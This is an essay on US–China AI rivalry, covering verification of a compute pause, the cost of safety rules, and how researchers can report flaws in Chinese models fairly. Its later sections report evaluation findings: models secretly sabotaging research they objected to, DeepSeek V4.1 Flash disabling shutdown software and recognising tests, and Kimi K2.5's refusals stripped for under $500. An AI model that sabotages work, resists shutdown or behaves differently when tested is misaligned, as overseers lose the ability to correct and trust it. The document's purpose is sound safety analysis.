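A conditional pause needs a way to detect cheating, and the details of one proposal show how little this has to do with safety reports. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger wants the two countries to limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. AI that improves itself would need huge amounts of additional computing power, so Wenger (2026), in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, expects even a crude limit to cause a significant delay. He would copy three methods from nuclear inspections:

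- Each country would declare its largest data centers, as countries declare nuclear sites. Satellites can see them, and their heat and power use are hard to hide.
- Inspectors would track processors and memory chips, as they now track nuclear material. Advanced AI chips pass through only a few points in the supply chain.
- Inspectors would visit declared sites regularly and could demand access at short notice if they suspected something.

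Wenger also thinks companies would benefit. Each fears losing its position if it slows down alone, but customers are years away from using everything current models can do, so a joint slowdown would give revenue time to catch up with spending. He accepts that the stock market would probably fall as a result.

None of these inspections would require trusting a lab's account of its own testing. Inspectors could measure a company's electricity use whether or not it had ever published a system card. Complaints about missing safety reports therefore have almost no bearing on whether outsiders can verify compliance with this kind of agreement.

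The nuclear precedent is weaker than Wenger suggests, though. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly cover countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, not the nuclear powers, but an AI agreement would have to inspect the two strongest countries. North Korea also left the treaty and built a bomb. Tracking chips may also be harder than it sounds. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Alexander, 2025) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Smuggling would thus roughly triple what China adds. The US agency responsible for stopping it has only about $50 million a year for the task, so a serious inspection system might do much better, but the present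 record is poor. A cap on big data centers would also miss developers who spread their training over smaller sites or learn to do more with fewer chips, as Chinese labs already have to.

Criticism also matters less when inspections work well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American leaders see a 30% chance that China would cheat on a pause, and a damning report about a Chinese lab raises it to 50%. Without inspections, the risk they see of undetected cheating also rises from 30% to 50%, but if inspectors would catch nine cheats out of ten, it rises only from 3% to 5%. With good inspections, American leaders could be confident enough to choose restraint in an assurance game even if they thought badly of every lab in China. Pause advocates therefore have more to gain from research on verification than from protecting the reputation of Chinese companies.

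### From a lab's conduct to a treaty

The weakest part of the argument for racing is the inference that the Chinese government would act in bad faith because a lab is careless, since a lab that skips its risk tests today isn't breaking any agreement. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would have a reason to punish a company that exposed them to accusations of cheating.

Several American companies have weakened or dropped safety commitments, including Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Few Americans would conclude from this that the US government would cheat on a treaty. If that inference is poor, the conduct of Chinese labs isn't enough to show that the Chinese government would cheat either. That would take further evidence, such as proof that the government told a lab to skip its tests.

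The Chinese government's record in negotiations is more relevant than any lab's, and it is mixed. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' view that Beijing has long dissembled in arms control and military communication, and would use AI talks as a cover for complaining about export controls. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, diplomats rather than technical experts led China's delegation, and the talks made no meaningful progress. But the two countries have reached limited agreements on specific issues before, and China has paid more attention to AI risks as the technology has advanced.

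Some misconduct by companies is relevant to whether a treaty could be enforced. If a lab hides smuggled chips or opens thousands of fake accounts to copy a competitor's model, it has shown that it will deceive people trying to enforce a rule, and treaty inspectors would have to deal with the same behavior. Carelessness about testing is different, because a careless lab may be open about the tests it skips. Accusations of smuggling and fraud, which come mostly from American officials and competitors, are therefore a more serious problem for pause advocates than safety researchers' usual complaints.

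If Chinese labs are careless and there is no agreement, they will still build similar systems soon after America does, even if America wins the race by a few months. A lead helps only if America can use it to stop those labs or make their systems harmless. People who believe in the strong race narrative think it can, but for those who doubt this, every new example of carelessness is another reason to seek an agreement that covers everyone.

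### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

Opponents of domestic safety rules also point to China, even though the rules would not stop anyone from building AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to calculate the cost of the main bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills focused on requiring the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, tell the government if so, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

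Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People who worked at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. Later demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1%.

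America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which Alexander considered equal to a lead of one to two years. A 2% rise in cost reduces a tenfold advantage to

10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

If every tenfold increase in computing power is worth one to two years, a 2% difference is worth about three to six days (log₁₀(1.02) times one to two years).

Alexander also considered the possibility that he was badly wrong and that there would be ten such burdens, each adding 10% to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and cut the advantage to fivefold, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by four to seven months. That would be serious now, since CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only about eight months behind the leading models.

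Alexander answered that chip sales matter far more. The Institute for Progress projected that letting Nvidia sell its better chips to China would shrink America's advantage in new computing power to about twofold. Yet some people who oppose safety rules because of China, such as David Sacks, have supported chip sales. Alexander also thought safety rules might help America compete, because SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their models from theft, and technology for tracking chips would hinder smugglers. He said visible American concern about safety could also help Chinese advocates of caution.

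In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the economist and blogger Rohit Krishnan replied that he mostly agreed with these points but not with the conclusion. He argues that the money spent on testing is a poor measure of its burden, because compliance slows down everyone who has to wait for it. At Facebook, for example, about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department, but he thinks they hold the business back by much more than that. Talented young researchers may also avoid a company with more compliance work, and rules tend to grow after they pass.

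Krishnan also doubts that China will stay content to follow. Alexander had argued that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence and hope to win by using AI widely in factories, robots and weapons. Krishnan points out that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, says he believes in it. Krishnan adds that the Communist Party can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity.

He then lists five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves itself and how much the rules slow companies down. Each has four possible levels, which gives 1,024 possible futures, and he thinks Alexander's argument holds in only some of them. If AI starts to improve itself, the race is close and the rules cause real delay, the result could be a disaster for America. If AI develops gradually, losing would mean becoming more like Europe, which he considers bearable. He had Claude assign probabilities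 to these futures but does not claim the probabilities are accurate.

Krishnan is right that measuring a rule's cost in dollars can miss the delay it causes. A rule that postpones every model by a month takes a month off the lead even if it uses no chips. But the Facebook example doesn't show how large the delay would be, because he doesn't measure how much the lawyers slow the company. A month's delay before release also need not slow a company's research by a month if it can train its next model while it tests the last one. Krishnan supports some measures, including whistleblower protection and testing before release, and wants people to argue about particular rules instead of safety regulation in general.

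Alexander and Krishnan's disagreement also affects how well an opponent of regulation can use a careless Chinese lab as an argument. If Alexander is right, a lab that skips these tests saves 1% or 2% of its training costs, and America loses almost nothing by requiring them. If Krishnan is right, the lab may gain real speed, and its carelessness becomes a better argument against American rules. A critic who calls the tests cheap can therefore blame the Chinese lab for skipping them without suggesting that American labs should skip them too.

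Alexander's defense of safety rules may persuade a skeptical senator to support SB 53, but it reinforces the race narrative much more directly than a complaint about DeepSeek's testing would. He accepts the race for the purposes of the essay and writes of safety advocates that "we actually want to win the race with China."

### Safety work without a slowdown

Other writers would set aside the question of a pause and start with what each country can do in its own interest. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel," the United States and China would each reduce the risks from its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. They would meet to share information about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now and would treat any as a bonus.

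Sharing test methods carries some risk, because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, America should probably want even an adversary to use it. He also insists that China should not get more chips in the talks by promising more safety work, since reluctant safety work would achieve little.

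Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du take a similar position in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma but argue that America can cooperate on safety without having to trust China, share its best models or slow its own work, because an AI-driven cyberattack could spread through software that both countries use. Trump and Xi's September agreement to set up an AI safety channel, reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), fits this approach.

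Faulting a Chinese lab does little to weaken the case for parallel work, which doesn't depend on the lab being careful. If a Chinese developer has no good test for whether its models can evade human control, Americans have more reason to share one. Accurate criticism can also provide some of what Sheehan wants from the talks. He warns that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume the worst, and a report listing which tests a lab ran and which it skipped leaves them less to guess about.

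Criticism can still discourage a lab from being open. Zhang and Du note that a developer who reports a failure makes everyone safer but bears the burden alone. If Tencent published a worrying test result and then saw it quoted in a congressional speech, the company would have a reason to publish less next time.

Some pause advocates have a deeper objection to this approach. They think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so two countries that exchange tests while racing may both still lose control. Sheehan concedes that parallel work might not be enough and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly. They would need a stronger agreement at a more dangerous time, and reaching it would be easier if each already knew how the other's labs tested their models.

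## Can a Chinese lab be criticized without feeding the race narrative?

A researcher who publishes a finding about a Chinese model chooses the wording, the models to compare it with and who sees the results first, but other people write the headlines and speeches about it. Careful publication can therefore make it harder for hawks to use the finding, but can't prevent them from doing so, and most of the precautions have drawbacks.

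### Advice from peace campaigners

American peace groups have faced a similar problem for years. They want to object to some of the Chinese government's actions without helping people who want a confrontation. *No Cold War With China*, which Win Without War published in January 2021 and last updated in January 2026, gives campaigners eight messages. These include that pandemics and climate change require cooperation with China, that fearmongering feeds racism in the United States, and that aggressive rhetoric undermines people in China who are fighting for change.

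Win Without War's eight messages for campaigners include one about "serious concerns with the actions of the Chinese government" in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and elsewhere. It blames the government rather than the country, and immediately proposes diplomacy involving many countries and global rules that protect workers in both China and the United States. A safety researcher could copy this structure by naming who did what and asking for a rule that binds both sides.

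Other parts would not transfer well. The guidance blames "war hawks, and the corporate elite" for the new Cold War, which may rouse supporters but would put off many of the officials who could require safety tests. The version on the group's website also cites no polls or studies showing that the messages work.

*Responsible US–China Policy* (2026), by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, suggests phrases for election candidates to use and to avoid. It advises them not to say that America has lost if China "wins" in AI, and to say instead that America cannot lead in innovation if it cuts itself off from such a dynamic competitor. The replacement drops the idea that one country must lose but keeps American leadership as the goal, so new wording can leave much of the race narrative in place.

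The institute's advice on human rights is more useful here. The institute tells candidates to speak clearly about abuses and apply the same standards to everyone, because criticism loses credibility when governments use it for geopolitical advantage. It also warns that ideological crusades help Beijing portray Chinese reformers as foreign agents. The institute cites no polls either, and both documents offer campaigners' judgment. The closest experiment, Zhang and Dafoe's survey, found that even an openly nationalist article about AI barely changed opinion.

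### Naming the model and choosing the comparison

Naming the company and the model makes it harder for readers to treat one lab's fault as China's. Sourbut found this problem in sentences with "China" as their subject. If a regulator shares the blame, researchers can also name the agency. Anonymous results, like most from the Chinese institute CAICT, protect companies from foreign hawks, but customers can't act on a warning about an unnamed model.

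Running the same published test on American and Chinese models lets readers check whether nationality matters. It also tests the assumption behind the argument that the more careful country must win. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example, in which 12 models from six companies were placed in a simulated AI lab. Each model worked as a research agent on an experiment it had objected to, to see whether it would secretly tamper with the work.

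Nearly all the sabotage came from an American model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did it in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did it once. The other ten models, including China's DeepSeek V4 and several of Anthropic's, never did.

Such a comparison is also easy to misuse. Someone could write a headline saying that a Chinese model committed sabotage and Claude did not. But one case of sabotage in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%, and no cases in 20 runs with a rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models for this reason. They also developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may have done well because nobody had searched as hard for its weaknesses.

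A fair comparison requires time, money, and models released in similar ways. Testing an American open-weight model alongside Chinese ones helps. Adding a model from a third country also helps, because the results then look less like a contest between the US and China.

### Separating the complaints, asking for a remedy and giving credit

Evaluations of Chinese models often cover weapons, censorship and data storage in the same document. A reader who learns that a model helps with cyberattacks and also repeats Party slogans may come away disliking China more, which is one way criticism can feed the race narrative. In China, the political findings make it easier for state media to present the whole document as an attack on the political system. Publishing the severe risks separately reduces both problems. Critics may then accuse the researcher of ignoring repression, but a second report on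 censorship would answer them.

Stating a remedy makes it harder for others to use a finding's credibility to support a different policy. Suppose a summary recommends that every developer test for a certain fault before publishing a model's weights. A senator who cites the finding to support a ban on Chinese models would have to leave out the recommendation, and opponents could point to the omission. But a testing group that recommends laws looks less neutral, and people who dislike the law may start to doubt the test. To avoid this, the group could recommend only what the developer should fix.

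Crediting improvements makes criticism more believable and lets a report raise trust as well as lower it. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, did this when it tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

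The first number is still bad, but users can learn from the second how to reduce the danger. Fangcun also disclosed that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access. A company may advertise the good half of such a report. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### Before publication

Sending the findings to the developer first lets it correct errors and fix the fault before attackers read about it. People in China may also be less likely to see the report as an ambush. But the developer may not answer. Four of nine companies did not complete the Future of Life Institute's survey for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index: China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)).

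Waiting is also risky when a company is about to publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published their assessment on July 23. If they had given Moonshot a month to reply, the warning would have come too late to affect the release. A short, fixed deadline for replies is better, and the final report should say whether the developer replied.

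Publishing in Chinese lets the engineers who could fix a fault read the findings themselves instead of hearing about them from the Global Times. It also helps to frame criticism in terms of concerns both countries share. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found strong overlap in concerns about transparency and reliability, but weak overlap on privacy. A complaint that a lab published no risk tests is about transparency, and a Chinese AI safety standard already requires companies to disclose certain information about their models.

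The researchers collected these documents in April 2024, so official language may have changed since then. Shared words can also have different meanings, as Colville found when he looked at what "safety" means in Chinese standards.

Chinese co-authors would make a report harder to dismiss as foreign hostility, the problem Gruffydd-Jones studied, but they would take a larger personal risk than the Americans. If a member of Congress quotes the paper in a speech about beating China, the Chinese authors may have to explain themselves to their university. Citing published Chinese tests, such as Fangcun's, doesn't require anyone to take that risk.

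### An invented example

The company, models and results in this example are all invented. The first version invites hawkish use:

> **China unleashes bioweapon AI**
>
> China is releasing dangerous AI with no regard for safety. Its newest model, Tingyu-4, helped with 72% of requests about biological weapons. It also repeats Communist Party propaganda and stores Americans' data in China. American labs invest in safety while Beijing races ahead without guardrails.

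A more careful version could report the same test like this:

> **Open-weight models from three countries help with biological weapons**
>
> Tingyu-4, an open-weight model from Tingyu AI, can give untrained people useful help towards making a biological weapon. It answered 72 of 100 test questions written by a virologist. We gave the same questions to three other open-weight models, and an American model answered 65, a French model 58 and another Chinese model 31. Tingyu AI's previous model answered 88. Tingyu AI has published no tests for this risk. We sent it our results two weeks ago, and it has since added a filter to its online service, but the filter does not protect downloaded copies. Developers in every country should test for this ability before they publish a model's weights, and should withhold the weights if the model fails.

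Each change has a reason:

- **The actor.** "China" becomes Tingyu AI, because the test was of one company's model. "No regard for safety" becomes a fact that readers can check, that the company has published no tests for this risk.
- **The comparison.** The first version praises American labs without testing any. In the second, the gap between Tingyu-4 and the American model could easily be chance, since the margin of error on a difference between two such scores is about 13 points. The gap of 41 points between the two Chinese models could not.
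- **The other complaints.** Propaganda and data storage have nothing to do with biological weapons, so they belong in a separate report.
- **The remedy.** A rule for developers in every country replaces the sentence about Beijing racing ahead. It would also apply to the American model.
- **The credit.** The second version reports that Tingyu-4 did better than its predecessor and that the company responded. It also says why the response was not enough.
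- **The danger.** The first sentence now says what the model can do and for whom, which is more alarming than an unexplained percentage.

A hawk could still quote only that first sentence. But a reporter who checks the source would find the American result a few lines down, and the American developer would have to explain its result too.

### How others retold careful work

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, a 2026 paper, follows some of this advice. It names the model in its title and compares it with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, and two American ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The researchers came from several universities, the research center Constellation and Anthropic's fellowship program. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 454* (2026), K2.5 was about as capable as the American models in areas with both peaceful and military uses, but it refused significantly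 fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It also scored worse than the American models on misaligned behavior and was more likely to help people misuse it.

K2.5's safeguards were easy to remove. With less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, an expert cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. In a censorship test, K2.5 refused more questions about sensitive Chinese politics than the American models did, but fewer than DeepSeek's did. Clark had not seen an equivalent test on sensitive Western topics, so found it hard to tell whether the result reflected repression or cultural fluency.

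Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, gave this summary the heading "How are Chinese models different to American ones?" and saw "a very real east-west divide" in the alignment scores. Two models from each country are not enough to establish a national divide. Both Chinese models were open-weight and both American ones were closed, and the comparison included no models from Google, Meta or xAI. Clark also pointed out that K2.5's problems were less severe than DeepSeek's, and suggested that smarter models tend to be superficially safer. If so, differences in ability might account for part of the gap.

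Clark also called K2.5's problems "safety hiccups" and thought the research mostly proved that Moonshot had made a very good model. His retelling tied the result to nationality more than the evidence allowed. It also understated the danger of safeguards that can be removed for $500. Clark didn't use the result to argue for a harder line on China, but Chinese readers could reasonably notice that a co-founder of Anthropic was reporting a comparison in which Anthropic's model did well.

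Rankings are especially easy to turn into a contest between countries. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies, which only works if people can see who did badly. The Independent reported that US companies had the best marks in the December 2025 edition and Chinese companies the lowest, although Meta and xAI were also in the lower group. The summer 2026 edition gave an F to one company each from the United States, China and France, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek and Axios both ran headlines about the whole industry. Because these were different outlets, the grades may not explain the change in framing, but failing grades for companies from three countries are hard to present as a US–China race.

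A chart's layout can also encourage readers to see the results as a comparison between countries. In its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI plots the most capable American and Chinese models against each other over time. A safety researcher could group the same models by developer or by whether their weights are open.

A headline can leave out US models even when the study it reports on compares models from both countries. In Neo Research's study of evaluation awareness, Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%, all below Claude 4.5 Opus. The headline of Chow's article began "Like US models, Chinese AI", but The Next Web's headline mentioned only Chinese models, and Claude's higher score appeared partway through the article.

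The SemiAnalysis count was reported less accurately. China Economic Review's headline shortened the list of nine companies to "Chinese AI firms," which is reasonable. But the Russian site SecurityLab ran a headline that translates roughly as "Cheaper, meaner and no sniveling: China threw out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley." The researchers had counted companies' missing test results, while this headline described a deliberate decision by the whole country, made to beat a rival.

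Researchers can make this less likely by putting the comparison in both their headline and a short quotable sentence. Busy reporters may copy them, though an editor who wants a story about China will still write one.

### When the comparison hides the danger

Framing that calms the race narrative can also make a dangerous model seem harmless. Shen (2026) wrote in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that a British and American assessment of K3 challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. K3 scored 32% on a test of developing exploits, compared with an average of 76% for the leading American models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

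But K3 had also completed the simulated attack on a company network once. A hospital with weak security is no safer just because other models are better at breaking in, particularly if those models are closed and their makers can block attackers.

Later in the same assessment, CAISI described this danger well. It first wrote that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access, and then explained how the simulation was easier than a real attack. If a researcher put all the caveats first, along with praise for Moonshot and a paragraph on American models, many people would stop reading before the warning.

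The precautions also matter less as the danger grows. If a newly released open-weight model could help a novice make a pandemic pathogen, researchers should immediately tell the developer, governments and the sites that host the model, and warn the public without explaining how to misuse it. They could add the American comparison and the Chinese translation later.
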